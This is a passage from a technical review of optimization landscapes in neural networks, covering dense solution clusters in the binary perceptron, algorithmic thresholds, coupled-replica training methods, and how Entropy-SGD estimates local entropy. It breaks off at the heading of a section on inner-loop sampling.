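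Key ideas in the proof came from GPT-6, a language model from OpenAI. Working from Gong and Li's notes, it suggested a restricted way of counting that led to their first version, which covered only normally distributed patterns. It then proposed the random number of patterns, which extended the result to other kinds of patterns and to the symmetric version. They checked the mathematics and wrote the final proof.

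### Connected clusters

Abbe, Li and Sly proved in 2022 that a rare, well-connected cluster of solutions exists, at least when α is small. One can get from any solution in the cluster to any other by flipping one weight at a time, passing only through solutions. Some solutions in the cluster differ in nearly all N weights. An efficient algorithm finds solutions in it by setting the weights in stages, using majority votes among the patterns. According to Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly also proved that in the symmetric version, clusters spanning a fixed fraction of the weights exist at every α below capacity.

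This is good support for the 2015 picture, but a long connected cluster could still be very thin. The 2015 calculation describes something stronger, cores in which almost every setting is a solution, and the proofs on density are still far from establishing that.

Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, studied dense regions through groups of y solutions that are all the same distance apart. A dense core has to contain such groups for every y. For example, if two solutions each differ from the center in 10% of the weights, they typically differ from each other in 18%. For y = 2 they proved, apart from one numerical optimization, that at small α exponentially many pairs exist at any distance proportional to N, however small the proportion. Such close pairs are necessary for a dense core but far from sufficient. For y =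 3 and y = 4 they could prove only upper limits on α, and for larger groups they relied on the replica method.

### What efficient algorithms provably achieve

Proofs that algorithms for the ordinary perceptron work used to cover much smaller values of α than experiments did. In 1998 Kim and Roche proved that an efficient algorithm works for α below 0.005, and in 2025 Li, Schramm and Zhou raised this bound to 0.1. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, more than tripled the bound with an algorithm that sets one weight at a time and never revises it.

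This online algorithm sees the first entry of every pattern and sets the first weight, then sees the second entries and sets the second weight, and so on. Each pattern has a running sum that must end at zero or above. By choosing signs well, the algorithm can push the running sums upward a little at each step, but the total push is limited, and with a larger α more patterns have to share it. In the limit of large N, each running sum behaves like a random walk with an adjustable drift. Jo and Lee showed that the highest α an online algorithm can handle is

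α = 2/(πE),

where E is the smallest limit on the average squared drift that still allows every walk to finish above zero. Computer-assisted calculations put E between 1.736 and 1.944, so the threshold lies between 0.327 and 0.367. Below it, their fast algorithm almost always succeeds. Above it, no online algorithm succeeds reliably, even with unlimited computing time.

The limit doesn't apply to SBPI, which reaches 0.69 in experiments, because SBPI keeps revising all the weights.

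Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, found exact limits for a broader class of algorithms, those whose output changes at most in proportion to a change in the patterns. This class includes many gradient-based methods. Their theorem concerns a smooth score averaged over patterns instead of the requirement that every pattern be classified correctly, and deriving a value of α for the binary perceptron from it will take further work. Still, it gives "rare dense cluster" a precise meaning as a densely branching tree of solutions, which is closer to the 2015 picture than a thread is. The distance between two solutions in the tree depends on how far back their branches split.

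### Why algorithms miss isolated solutions

Even if well-connected regions exist, algorithms could in principle be finding isolated solutions, because there are exponentially many of them and some might have a feature that makes them easy to find.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, ruled out much of this possibility. They studied stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly, and proved that at any α such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. They also proved that a stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one. Kim and Roche's algorithm is stable in this sense.

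*Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) proves that an online algorithm's probability of finding an isolated solution goes to zero as N grows, at every α. Suppose the algorithm has 900 weights left to set and is heading for a solution with no other solution within 1,000 flips. Only one setting of those 900 weights can produce such a solution, because two would be at most 900 flips apart. The algorithm must therefore get all 900 signs right.

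The remaining entries are random and could have arrived in any order, so a successful algorithm must be able to choose the right sign for each weight at any point in the order. Earlier entries don't help it choose, so it might as well use one fixed rule for all the remaining weights. Under a fixed rule, the sums behave like normal random numbers. But if the completion is unique, flipping any one of the last signs must make some pattern wrong, so all patterns must be right and at least one must be right by only a small margin. Random sums rarely meet both conditions.

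The proof works even when the nearest other solution is only slightly more than (log N)⁴ flips away. Together with Gong and Li's theorem, it implies that any online algorithm that succeeds finds atypical solutions, as the 2015 explanation requires. Whether the same holds for SBPI and reinforced belief propagation depends on whether they are stable in the required sense.

### Where efficient search should break down

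In the symmetric version, researchers know most about the case where α is small and the band narrows. At α = 0.01, solutions exist until κ falls to about 10⁻³⁰. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022) showed in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* that efficient search becomes difficult at much larger κ. As Barbier and colleagues summarize the result, an online algorithm by Bansal and Spencer works when κ is at least a constant times √α, while a barrier to many algorithms appears when κ is at most another constant times √(α/log(1/α)). Without the constants, the two expressions are 0.1 and 0.047 at α = 0.01. The theorem requires α to be small enough, and the proof for the algorithm covers patterns with entries of +1 and −1.

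The barrier is an overlap gap. In its simplest form, the argument considers a list of patterns that changes gradually into an unrelated list. The solution that a stable algorithm returns also changes gradually, so its overlap with the original solution passes through every intermediate value. If no two solutions along the way can have an overlap in some intermediate range, the algorithm must fail somewhere. An overlap gap is therefore strong evidence against stable algorithms, but it doesn't exclude all fast ones. Stojnic (2025), in *Binary perceptron computational gap*, points to shortest-path problems, which fast algorithms can solve despite an overlap gap.

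Barbier and colleagues asked whether local entropy leads to the same boundary. As reference points they used solutions that are typical for a narrower band. Such a solution has room to spare on every pattern, so other solutions can survive close to it in the wider band. They proved that, for small α, the local entropy at distance d around it approaches

h(d) + α × (average of log p),

where h(d) = −d log d − (1−d) log(1−d) measures the number of settings at distance d, and p is the probability that a random one of them still solves a given pattern. The proof assumes that the entropy varies little between datasets, which they did not establish.

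Solving the formula numerically gives two thresholds for κ. Above 1.429 × √(α/log(1/α)), the local entropy rises steadily with distance. Below that it has a peak and a dip, and below 1.239 × √(α/log(1/α)) there is a range of distances with no solutions. The overlap gap has the same dependence on α, which is encouraging because the two methods are quite different. But Bansal and Spencer's algorithm provably works only for bands wider by a factor that grows as α shrinks, and nobody knows whether a better algorithm could remove this factor.

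The same work also corrects a 2015 result by Baldassi and colleagues, who found no trace of dense regions in the standard one-step replica equations. Barbier and colleagues found clusters with exponentially many solutions in these equations, at parameter values that others had not examined because they lie far outside the range that describes typical solutions. Part of the relevant curve has a shape that physicists used to dismiss as unphysical.

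At larger α, most of the evidence comes from non-rigorous calculations. For the symmetric version at κ = 1, Baldassi and colleagues found that the local entropy stops rising steadily with distance at α ≈ 1.58, or 87% of the capacity of 1.815. In the ordinary perceptron, this change occurs at 0.77, or 92% of capacity. They used the simplest replica assumption and expected the corrections to 1.58 to be small. They noted that nobody has directly observed the fragmented dense regions that should exist at α above the change, arguably because such regions are so hard to find.

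Stojnic's paper on the computational gap analyzes the ordinary perceptron with a series of increasingly detailed approximations. The second level gives the correct capacity, α ≈ 0.8331. The estimate then falls to 0.7764 at the fifth level, by which point successive levels differ by only about 0.001. A set of internal parameters also stops being in decreasing order after the second level. Stojnic interprets the lower value as the limit for efficient algorithms. It can't be a better estimate of the capacity, but that doesn't prove it has anything to do with algorithms. The best argument for the interpretation is a similar pattern in a variant of the Hopfield network, where known algorithms come close to the higher-level estimates.

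| α in the ordinary perceptron | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.327 to 0.367 | Online algorithms stop working | Proof by Jo and Lee |
| 0.75 to 0.77 | The best solvers stop finding solutions | Experiments |
| 0.77 to 0.78 | Local entropy stops behaving regularly | Replica calculation and Stojnic's separate method |
| 0.776 | Higher-level estimates settle | Numerical calculation by Stojnic |
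| 0.833 | Solutions run out | Computer-assisted proof |

Even if the estimates between 0.75 and 0.78 agree for a reason, they don't establish which property of the landscape matters. Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, counts chains of solutions in which each one lies very close to the next. In this non-rigorous calculation for the symmetric version, such chains exist only below a critical α. Barbier argues that local algorithms succeed when they can enter and follow these chains, and notes that standard Monte Carlo search has trouble moving around even where solutions have others nearby. If that is right, the number of solutions near a reference is a useful sign of an accessible region, but an algorithm needs connections between them.

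Scardecchia found a related discrepancy in a recurrent network, where states that no longer change correspond to solutions. Dense clusters of these states appear once each unit's connection to itself is strong enough. A search that targets dense regions can reach them, but a simple update rule needs an even stronger self-connection, and how much stronger depends on the network's size.

### Networks with continuous weights

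With continuous weights, solutions are no longer isolated in the same sense. If a network classifies every pattern correctly with some margin, it still classifies them correctly after any small enough change to its weights, so a volume of other solutions surrounds each such solution. Local entropy is then the logarithm of the volume of solutions within or at a given distance. The length of the weight vector has to stay fixed, because multiplying all of a perceptron's weights by ten increases distances without changing any label.

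A single-layer perceptron with continuous weights is a poor test because its solutions form one convex region, with no separate valleys to compare. Physicists therefore add a hidden layer or let each sum fall below zero by up to a fixed amount, either of which makes the problem non-convex.

The main results come from two calculations by Baldassi and various colleagues, both of which use the replica method and assume random patterns and very large networks. *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima* (2020) studies one- and two-layer networks and finds a few very wide minima among many narrower ones. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) traces wide minima to solutions with large margins, meaning that the weighted sum for every pattern is far from the decision threshold. Large-margin solutions are exponentially rare, but they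 tend to cluster in particular regions, surrounded by solutions with smaller margins.

A perceptron illustrates the connection between margin and width. Suppose a pattern's sum, divided by √N, is 0.1, and the weights move in a random direction until their overlap with the original weights is 0.99. The perceptron then mislabels the pattern with probability 24%. If the scaled sum had been 0.5, the probability would be 0.02%. The weights of a solution with large margins on every pattern can therefore move much further before the perceptron starts making mistakes.

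This also helps explain why the choice of loss matters. A loss that counts errors is zero for both of these patterns, so it does not favor the larger margin. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has the form log(1 + e^(−s)) for a pattern with two possible labels, where s is the network's score for the correct one. It is 0.64 at s = 0.1 and 0.05 at s = 3, so minimizing it favors larger margins. In the 2020 calculation, minimizers of cross-entropy do tend to lie in the wide minima of the error count. The activation function, which turns a hidden unit's sum into its output, also matters. In a separate 2019 calculation, Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina found that the rare dense regions are much denser with rectified linear units, which output the sum itself when it is positive and zero otherwise, than with units that output only its sign. The 2020 paper also includes networks that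 have no wide minima.

The threshold at 0.77 may not apply to continuous weights. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* compares binary and continuous versions of a perceptron that tolerates sums slightly below zero. In both, the local entropy of the widest regions stops rising steadily above some α. Algorithms for binary weights fail near that point, but those for continuous weights seem to keep finding solutions up to capacity. With continuous weights, the remaining solutions still have many others around them at every distance, so an algorithm does not get stuck when the widest regions break up.

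Applying these results to deep networks is still an analogy. The calculations cover random patterns and at most two layers, while a deep network learns from structured data through many interdependent layers, and nobody can calculate how its solutions are distributed. No theorem shows that its wide valleys correspond to the perceptron's dense regions, or that SGD finds them for the same reason. Chaudhari and colleagues took a quantity to maximize from the perceptron, and whether maximizing it helps a deep network has to be tested by experiment.

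## Coupled copies of a network as a search method

Entropy-driven Monte Carlo, which Baldassi and colleagues developed in 2015, must estimate local entropy with a slow run of belief propagation at every step, and it works only on problems where belief propagation gives a usable answer. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues, 2016) avoids this estimate by training several copies of the same network at once and pulling them toward one another. A wide region gives the copies more room than a narrow one to stay close together while each keeps its own loss low.

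### From a reweighted draw to real copies

The derivation starts from a weighted draw of reference settings, as in 2015. For a reference w*, the local free entropy is

Φ(w*) = log Σ exp(−βL(w) − γd(w, w*)), summed over all settings w,

where d is twice the number of weights on which w and w* differ. When β is very large, only solutions count, and Φ is essentially the score that Entropy-driven Monte Carlo maximized. At lower β, settings with a few errors count too. The draw picks w* with a probability proportional to exp(yΦ(w*)), so a larger y favors references with better surroundings.

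If y is a whole number, exp(yΦ) is the sum inside the logarithm raised to the power y, which is a product of y identical sums. Multiplying it out gives one term for every way of choosing y settings w¹, …, wʸ:

exp(yΦ(w*)) = Σ exp(−β[L(w¹) + … + L(wʸ)] − γ[d(w¹, w*) + … + d(wʸ, w*)])

Suppose there are only two settings, which contribute 0.5 and 0.3 to the original sum, and y = 2. The left side is 0.8² = 0.64. The right side has four terms, 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.09, which also add up to 0.64. Each term is the Gibbs weight of one arrangement of two copies.

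The right side is therefore the partition function of y copies of the network, each with its own loss and tied to the same reference by a pull of strength γ. Simulating the copies and the reference together, then keeping only the reference, gives exactly the reweighted draw without any need to compute Φ. The replica method uses the same expansion in analytical calculations, but here y is a small number such as 3 or 7, and the copies are actual networks held in memory.

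A few copies make a large difference. In the five-weight example, the solution with five neighbors scored about 1.74 times as high as the setting with one error. With three copies this ratio becomes 1.74³, or about 5, and with seven copies 1.74⁷, or about 48.

One can also remove the reference. Each of its weights has only two possible values, and summing over both gives a factor of 2cosh(γsᵢ) for weight i, where sᵢ is the sum of that weight's values across the copies. (The function cosh(x) is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ, so it grows as x moves away from zero in either direction.) This leaves a distribution over the copies alone:

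P(w¹, …, wʸ) ∝ exp(−β[L(w¹) + … + L(wʸ)]) × Π 2cosh(γsᵢ), with the product over all weights i.

With three copies and γ = 1, the cosh factor is 10.1 when all three agree on a weight and 1.5 when they split two to one, so agreement is favored by a factor of about 6.5. Baldassi and colleagues called this distribution the robust ensemble. The most probable reference is the majority vote of the copies on each weight. With well-chosen parameters, this reference often had a lower loss than the average loss of the copies, and Baldassi and colleagues used this comparison as an early check on a run.

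### Keeping the copies apart

The copies need noise to favor dense regions of solutions. Without it, an algorithm would only minimize the sum of the copies' losses and the pull between them, which reaches its minimum whenever all the copies are at the same solution, even an isolated one. Noise keeps scattering the copies, and they can scatter without raising their loss only in a region with many good settings. The noise comes from the temperature in simulated annealing and from the random batches in SGD.

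Gripon, Löwe and Vermet (2020), in *Some Remarks on Replicated Simulated Annealing*, analyzed a simplified landscape with one dense cluster of solutions and a much larger number of isolated ones. Suppose there are e¹⁰⁰ solutions in the cluster and e³⁰⁰ isolated ones. If the pull between copies is strong enough to stop them from occupying different isolated solutions, they must all share one, which leaves e³⁰⁰ arrangements. If the same pull still lets them spread out within the cluster, four copies have e⁴⁰⁰ arrangements there, e¹⁰⁰ times as many. They proved that, for large N and suitable values of y and γ, sufficiently slow annealing at a constant γ puts all the copies in the dense cluster with probability close to 1.

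They also proved that the preference disappears if γ grows without limit. The copies must then become identical, so each solution corresponds to exactly one arrangement of the copies, and the final distribution is uniform over solutions. This raises a concern about scoping, the practice of increasing γ during a run, which Baldassi and colleagues recommend.

The argument for scoping is that the copies should already be in a dense region by the time γ is large. The uniform distribution would matter only if the copies then had time to leave and explore everything else, which real runs don't allow. So the result doesn't refute scoping, but the case for it has to rest on the path the search takes, not on the final distribution.

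An algorithm can also control the distance between copies explicitly. In *Communication-Efficient Distributed Training for Collaborative Flat Optima Recovery in Deep Learning*, Dimlioglu and Choromanska (2025) train several copies of a deep network, with one force pulling each copy toward their average and another pushing it away. The pull grows with distance from the average while the push is constant, so they cancel at a distance equal to the push strength divided by the pull strength. For example, a push of 0.5 and a pull of 0.1 balance at a distance of 5. They prove that the copies settle near this distance when the learning rate is small and there are many copies.

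### Replicated simulated annealing

Baldassi and colleagues first applied the idea to simulated annealing, which gets stuck on the binary perceptron. Counting errors gives a search little guidance, so they instead counted the weights that would have to flip to correct each wrong pattern, and used the total over all patterns as the loss. A pattern whose weighted sum is −5 when it should be positive adds 3 to the loss, because each flip can raise the sum by 2.

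At each step, the algorithm picks a copy at random and proposes flipping one of its weights, with a bias toward flips that bring the copy closer to the others. It accepts the flip if the copy's loss does not rise, and otherwise with a probability that shrinks as β grows. Both β and γ increase by a fixed percentage at regular intervals. The run ends when any copy reaches zero loss. The comparison runs used the same number of copies with no pull between them.

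With three copies at α = 0.3, the number of steps grew as about N^1.7 when the copies were coupled and exponentially when they were not. At N = 6,401, the fitted curves give roughly 400,000 steps for the coupled version and 3 billion for the uncoupled one. The uncoupled version solved none of the problems of that size in a reasonable time. For a committee machine with five hidden units at α = 0.2, the number of steps also grew exponentially without coupling, but as about N² with it.

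The comparison is somewhat biased toward the coupled version. For each problem, Baldassi and colleagues reported the fastest run over a grid of parameter settings. The pull adds two parameters, so the grid had 98,400 settings with it and 600 without it. But they saw the same pattern when they chose settings by average performance across problems, and lucky settings are unlikely to explain a gap that widens so quickly with N.

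Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Limits and performances of algorithms based on simulated annealing*, tested the method on another problem, recovering a hidden coloring of a network. They gave each of 100,000 points one of five colors and connected only points of different colors. The algorithms then had to recover the coloring from the connections, which is easier when there are more of them. Ordinary annealing needed about 18 connections per point and belief propagation 16. At 17 connections per point, ordinary annealing failed on all ten networks, while two coupled copies recovered the coloring on nine. They calculated a limit of about 16 for coupled annealing, the same as for belief propagation.

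Their explanation is that ordinary annealing falls into one of a huge number of narrow traps, whereas the cluster around the hidden coloring is wider and has more room for several copies. Using more than two copies did not lower the limit further. They kept γ fixed at 1, so the gain came from the pull and not from scoping.

Results on handwritten digits were less impressive. Gripon and colleagues trained a single layer of 7,840 binary weights on MNIST. A moderate pull improved accuracy a little, and a strong one made it much worse. Networks trained with a moderate pull also lost the least accuracy when random weights were flipped, as expected in a wider region. Gripon and colleagues judged the overall gain over ordinary annealing to be small. There was little room for improvement because ordinary annealing already labeled 87.7% of test images correctly, about as many as the same classifier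 with continuous weights.

### Replicated SGD

Annealing is too slow for large networks, so Baldassi and colleagues also coupled copies trained by SGD. Binary weights can't take small steps, so each copy keeps a hidden continuous number vᵢ for every weight, and the weight wᵢ is the sign of that number. The training loop is:

1. Start all copies from the same random setting, and record the sum sᵢ of each weight across the copies.
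2. Pick a copy at random and draw a small batch of patterns.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the copy's binary weights, subtract η times the gradient from its hidden numbers v, and update the signs.
4. Add η′(tanh(γsᵢ) − wᵢ) to each hidden number, and update the signs and the sums.
5. After every pass through the patterns, raise γ by a fixed amount and continue.

η is the learning rate and η′ sets the size of the pull. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so step 4 compares the copy's weight with a softened majority vote. Suppose five of seven copies have +1 for some weight and two have −1, so sᵢ = 3. At γ = 1, the vote is 0.995, so a minority copy gets a push of almost 2η′ toward +1 and a majority copy gets almost none. At γ = 0.1, the vote is 0.29, so a minority copy gets a push of 1.29η′ toward +1 and a majority copy gets a push of 0.71η′ toward −1.

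That second push is an artifact of using two sets of numbers, since it acts on the copies even when they all agree. Baldassi and colleagues got essentially the same results without it.

The main test trained seven copies of a committee machine with 1,605 weights and five hidden units, using batches of 80 patterns. Without coupling, SGD could fit about 0.3 random patterns per weight, or some 480 patterns. With coupling, the capacity rose to almost 0.6 patterns per weight, or about 960. At 0.6, half of the ten runs found a solution, and the average error rate was 0.07%, or less than one misclassified pattern per run. Three copies with batches of ten did slightly worse, but still far better than uncoupled SGD.

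The pull also worked for the single-layer perceptron. With only one copy, updating binary weights through hidden numbers, one pattern at a time, fails on random patterns, and SBPI and CP+R add special rules to avoid this failure. Seven coupled copies with 1,601 weights solved all ten problems at α = 0.7, in an average of 4,371 passes. Each pass runs every pattern through every copy, so it takes about seven times as much computation as a pass with one network.

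Scoping usually helped, but setting γ to infinity from the start also gave a large improvement. The copies remain separate even then, because η′ stays finite and the random batches keep pushing them apart. For SGD, having any pull seems to matter more than raising γ gradually.

### Why reinforcement works

Reinforced belief propagation is one of the best solvers for the binary perceptron. Each round, it pushes every weight a little harder in the direction that weight already leans. Nobody had a good explanation for why this worked so well, but Baldassi and colleagues showed that coupled copies of a network lead to almost the same rule.

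They imagined y copies of the network, all exchanging messages in the usual way, with each weight also linked to the same weight in the other copies. If every copy behaves identically, only one needs to be simulated, with each weight receiving an extra message that stands for the other y − 1 copies. If the patterns alone give a weight a 60% chance of being +1, then with seven copies the extra message raises this chance to 72% at tanh γ = 0.5 and to 94% at infinite γ. They called the method focusing belief propagation.

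To compare it with reinforcement, let h be the total push on a weight and h₀ the part that comes from the patterns, both measured on a scale where pushes add. Reinforcement feeds back a fraction ρ of the total, so once the messages stop changing,

h = h₀ + ρh, which gives h = h₀/(1 − ρ).

In focusing belief propagation at infinite γ, each of the other y − 1 copies adds the same push as the patterns do:

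h = h₀ + (y − 1)h₀ = yh₀.

The two agree when y = 1/(1 − ρ). A reinforcement of 0.5 is equivalent to two copies and a reinforcement of 0.9 to ten, so raising ρ toward 1 is like adding more and more copies.

This only partly explains reinforcement. At infinite γ, true copies would be identical, but the approximation behind the extra message ignores the correlations that would make them identical. Baldassi and colleagues therefore call the exact match somewhat incidental. The connection is more convincing for schedules that raise γ and y gradually, which give nearly the same updates as reinforcement and work about equally well without relying on infinite γ from the start.

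Focusing belief propagation also estimates local entropy, so it can be used to check whether algorithms fail where dense regions disappear. On the same committee machine, it detected dense regions up to almost α = 0.6. At 0.6 it found them, and a solution, in seven of ten runs. At 0.7 it failed every time, shortly after the estimated local entropy became negative, a value no real count of solutions could give. Replicated SGD stopped working at the same point, although it uses gradients rather than messages. This agreement is good evidence that the dense regions matter, but the estimate comes from one of the algorithms being tested and could be wrong where its approximation fails.

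*Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* later used the method to collect perceptron solutions for study, with 20 virtual copies, 2,001 weights and 1,000 patterns. After γ had risen in 30 steps, the estimated probabilities were always concentrated on a single solution.

### Elastic Averaging SGD

A very similar algorithm already existed for deep networks. Zhang, Choromanska and LeCun (2014), in *Deep learning with Elastic Averaging SGD*, wanted to train one network on several processors without constant communication between them. Each processor, or worker, trains its own copy wᵃ, and a central server stores another copy w̃. Together they minimize the average loss of each copy plus (γ/2)‖wᵃ − w̃‖², added up over the workers. The updates are

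wᵃ ← wᵃ − η[gᵃ + γ(wᵃ − w̃)]

w̃ ← w̃ + ηγ Σ(wᵃ − w̃), summed over the workers,

where gᵃ is the worker's gradient on its own batch. Each worker follows its gradient while an elastic force pulls it toward the center, and an equal and opposite force pulls the center toward the worker. To save communication, the workers can apply the pull only once every several steps.

Replicated SGD has no separate center. With continuous weights, each copy is instead pulled toward the current average of the copies, whereas the center in Elastic Averaging SGD also averages over time. The other main difference is that Zhang and colleagues did not raise γ during training. Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues later applied replicated SGD to deep networks in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (2021). They raised γ by a factor of 10,000 over a run, so that the copies began far apart and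 ended close together.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve exploration as well as speed. They argued that a weak pull and infrequent communication let workers wander further from the center, which should help in a landscape with many local minima. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were consistent with this. Test error tended to fall as workers communicated less often, down to once every 64 steps, while DOWNPOUR, an earlier parallel method from Google, became unstable when workers communicated once every 16 steps. The lowest test error also fell as the number of workers rose from 4 to 16. With 16 workers and momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, the method reached 21% test error 11.1 times as fast as ordinary SGD with momentum on one processor. On ImageNet, eight workers reached 49% error 1.8 times as fast as the best competing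 method.

All workers had to start from the same weights, because training got stuck when they started from different random ones. A plausible reason is that averaging the weights of two copies can give a poor network, even when both compute nearly the same function. Their weights can still be very different, because swapping two hidden units leaves a network's output unchanged.

Baldassi and colleagues suggested that Elastic Averaging SGD works because deep networks also have wide regions of low loss, though they noted that momentum made the method's effect hard to isolate. Noise reduction is a simpler explanation for some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues showed that in a single bowl-shaped valley, averaging cancels noise in the workers' gradients, so the center's expected squared distance from the minimum shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of workers. More workers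 could therefore give a better network even if there were no wide valleys. Separating the two effects would require measuring the width of the solutions, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

Both methods also need memory and computation for every copy. Entropy-SGD instead estimates the pull toward a wide region with a single network.

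## How Entropy-SGD works

Before each update, Entropy-SGD samples weight settings near the current one, then moves the weights toward the average of those samples. The perceptron results and a measurement of the loss around trained deep networks motivated Chaudhari and colleagues to develop the method.

### The curvature of trained networks

The measurement concerns the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss:

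Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

Entry (i, j) of the Hessian H is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. Where the slope is zero, a small step s changes the loss by about ½sᵀHs. H always has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors. For a step along one of them, the change simplifies to ½h‖s‖², where h is the corresponding eigenvalue and the curvature of the loss in that direction.

In the digit-reading network with 47,000 weights, the near-zero eigenvalues were all smaller than 0.0001 in size, and the most negative eigenvalue was −0.46. A step of length 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.2 in the direction of highest curvature (almost 40) and lowers it by 0.0023 in the direction of most negative curvature. In most other directions, the same step changes the loss by less than 0.000001. The negative eigenvalues mean that training had not quite reached a minimum, though small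 further steps could lower the loss only slightly.

Even for this small network, the Hessian has 2.3 billion entries. The computation takes about a day on a machine with 256 GB of memory, according to the notes that Chaudhari and colleagues published with their code. They found similar spectra for two other small networks. In a fully connected network trained on digits, 90% of the eigenvalues were within 0.01 of zero, and in a recurrent network trained on text, almost 95% were within 0.00001. For an image network with 1.6 million weights, they used a substitute for the curvatures that is easier to compute, and about 95% of the substitute values were also near zero.

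Others have found the same pattern. At about the same time, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, computed exact Hessians for small networks trained on digits and found that adding hidden units mostly added eigenvalues near zero. Arjevani (2026), in a paper of the same title, calls the pattern persistent and traces it to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration of the network. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports an apparent exception, a language model with 120 billion parameters that has extremely large negative eigenvalues. However, the model's training data are not public, and it was tested on a standard set of text that it may not have learned closely, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a minimum of the loss on that text.

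Chaudhari and colleagues took these spectra as evidence that solutions that generalize well lie in wide valleys. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their evidence, because they did not measure any networks that generalized badly for comparison. Their algorithm is designed to find wide valleys.

### Local entropy for continuous weights

For binary weights, local entropy is the logarithm of a sum over settings. For continuous weights, the sum becomes an integral:

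F(w, γ) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

Every setting w′ contributes, but it contributes less the higher its loss and the further it is from w. This is the local free entropy from the work on coupled copies, with β = 1. If the weights were all +1 or −1, the distance penalty would also match the earlier one exactly, because the squared distance would be four times the number of weights that differ.

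The scope γ sets the size of the neighborhood. With β = 1 and a flat loss, the contributions follow a bell curve around w with a standard deviation of 1/√γ in each direction, which is 1 at γ = 1 and 0.01 at γ = 10,000. When γ is very large, only the loss at w matters, so maximizing F is the same as minimizing L. When γ is very small, F covers nearly the whole landscape wherever w is, so its value is almost the same for every w.

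The local entropy F differs from the ordinary entropy of the distribution over w′, which measures only how spread out the distribution is. A wide plateau has high ordinary entropy, but its F is low if every setting on it has a high loss.

F also differs from the average loss over the neighborhood. If half the neighborhood has a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 10, the average loss is 5. Averaging exp(−L) instead gives about 0.5, and taking the negative logarithm converts this back to a loss of 0.69. Regions with very high loss add almost nothing to the average of exp(−L), so it hardly matters whether their loss is 10 or 1,000. A point next to a steep rise in loss can therefore still score well if the loss is low across enough of the rest of its neighborhood.

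### The gradient

To maximize F, an algorithm needs its gradient. The weights w appear only in the distance penalty, so differentiating the integrand just multiplies it by −γ(w − w′). Dividing by the integral, as the derivative of a logarithm requires, turns the result into an average:

∇F(w, γ) = −γ(w − ⟨w′⟩)

The angle brackets stand for an average over settings w′ drawn with probability proportional to exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²), a Gibbs distribution with an added pull toward w. Gradient descent on −F therefore moves w toward the average of the low-loss settings around it, by an amount proportional to γ times the distance between w and that average.

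Suppose w is halfway between two equally deep valleys, at −1 and +1 along some direction, and the valley at +1 is wider and holds three times as much probability under this distribution. The average is then +0.5, so w moves toward the wider valley. The loss could be flat at w, in which case the gradient would not move SGD toward either valley.

*Deep Relaxation* (Chaudhari, Oberman and colleagues, 2017) gives a second form of the same gradient. The gap times γ equals the average of ∇L(w′) over the same distribution. So Entropy-SGD can also be described as following the average slope of the loss around w, weighted toward places where the loss is low.

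### The algorithm

No one can compute ⟨w′⟩ exactly for a network with thousands of weights, so Entropy-SGD estimates it by sampling. It uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. SGLD takes ordinary SGD steps and adds Gaussian noise to each one. With small enough steps and enough time, the points it visits follow the Gibbs distribution. One update of Entropy-SGD is:

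1. Set both the explorer w′ and the running average μ to the current weights w.
2. Draw a random batch and compute the gradient g of its loss at w′.
3. Update the explorer: w′ ← w′ − η′[g + γ(w′ − w)] + √η′ ε z, where z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for every weight.
4. Update the average: μ ← (1 − a)μ + aw′.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the explorer has taken K steps.
6. Update the weights: w ← w − ηγ(w − μ).

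Steps 2 to 5 form the inner loop, during which w stays fixed. The update does not use the loss gradient at w itself. The optimizer in the released code, *entropyoptim.lua*, computes this gradient but multiplies it by zero.

K is the number of inner steps, usually 20 for images and 5 for text. Each inner step needs its own gradient, so an update with K = 20 takes about as much computation as 20 updates of SGD. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore count effective epochs, which include the inner loop's passes over the data.

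Entropy-SGD has two learning rates. The inner rate η′ sets the step size of the inner loop, and Chaudhari and colleagues kept it fixed at a value between 0.1 and 1. Lowering it during training, as is common for SGD, made the results worse, because late in training the inner loop's steps were then too small to give a useful estimate. The outer rate η sets how far the weights w move toward the average of the inner loop's iterates. It can start at 1, much higher than is usual for SGD, because averaging makes each update less noisy.

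The thermal noise ε controls how much random motion the explorer has beyond what the random batches cause. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* that ε sets the temperature, with ε = √(2/β). The formula for F assumes β = 1, which would require ε ≈ 1.4, but Chaudhari and colleagues used ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, so β was at least 2 million.

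The averaging factor a determines how quickly the average forgets early samples. The explorer starts at w and needs time to move away, so later samples are more informative. The value of a differs between the original paper and the released code. In the paper, a is 0.75, so the last three samples make up 98% of the average. In the code, each new sample gets a weight of 0.25, and the last three make up 58%. With the first setting, μ is close to the explorer's final position, while with the second it is closer to an average over the explorer's path.

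### How well a short inner loop samples

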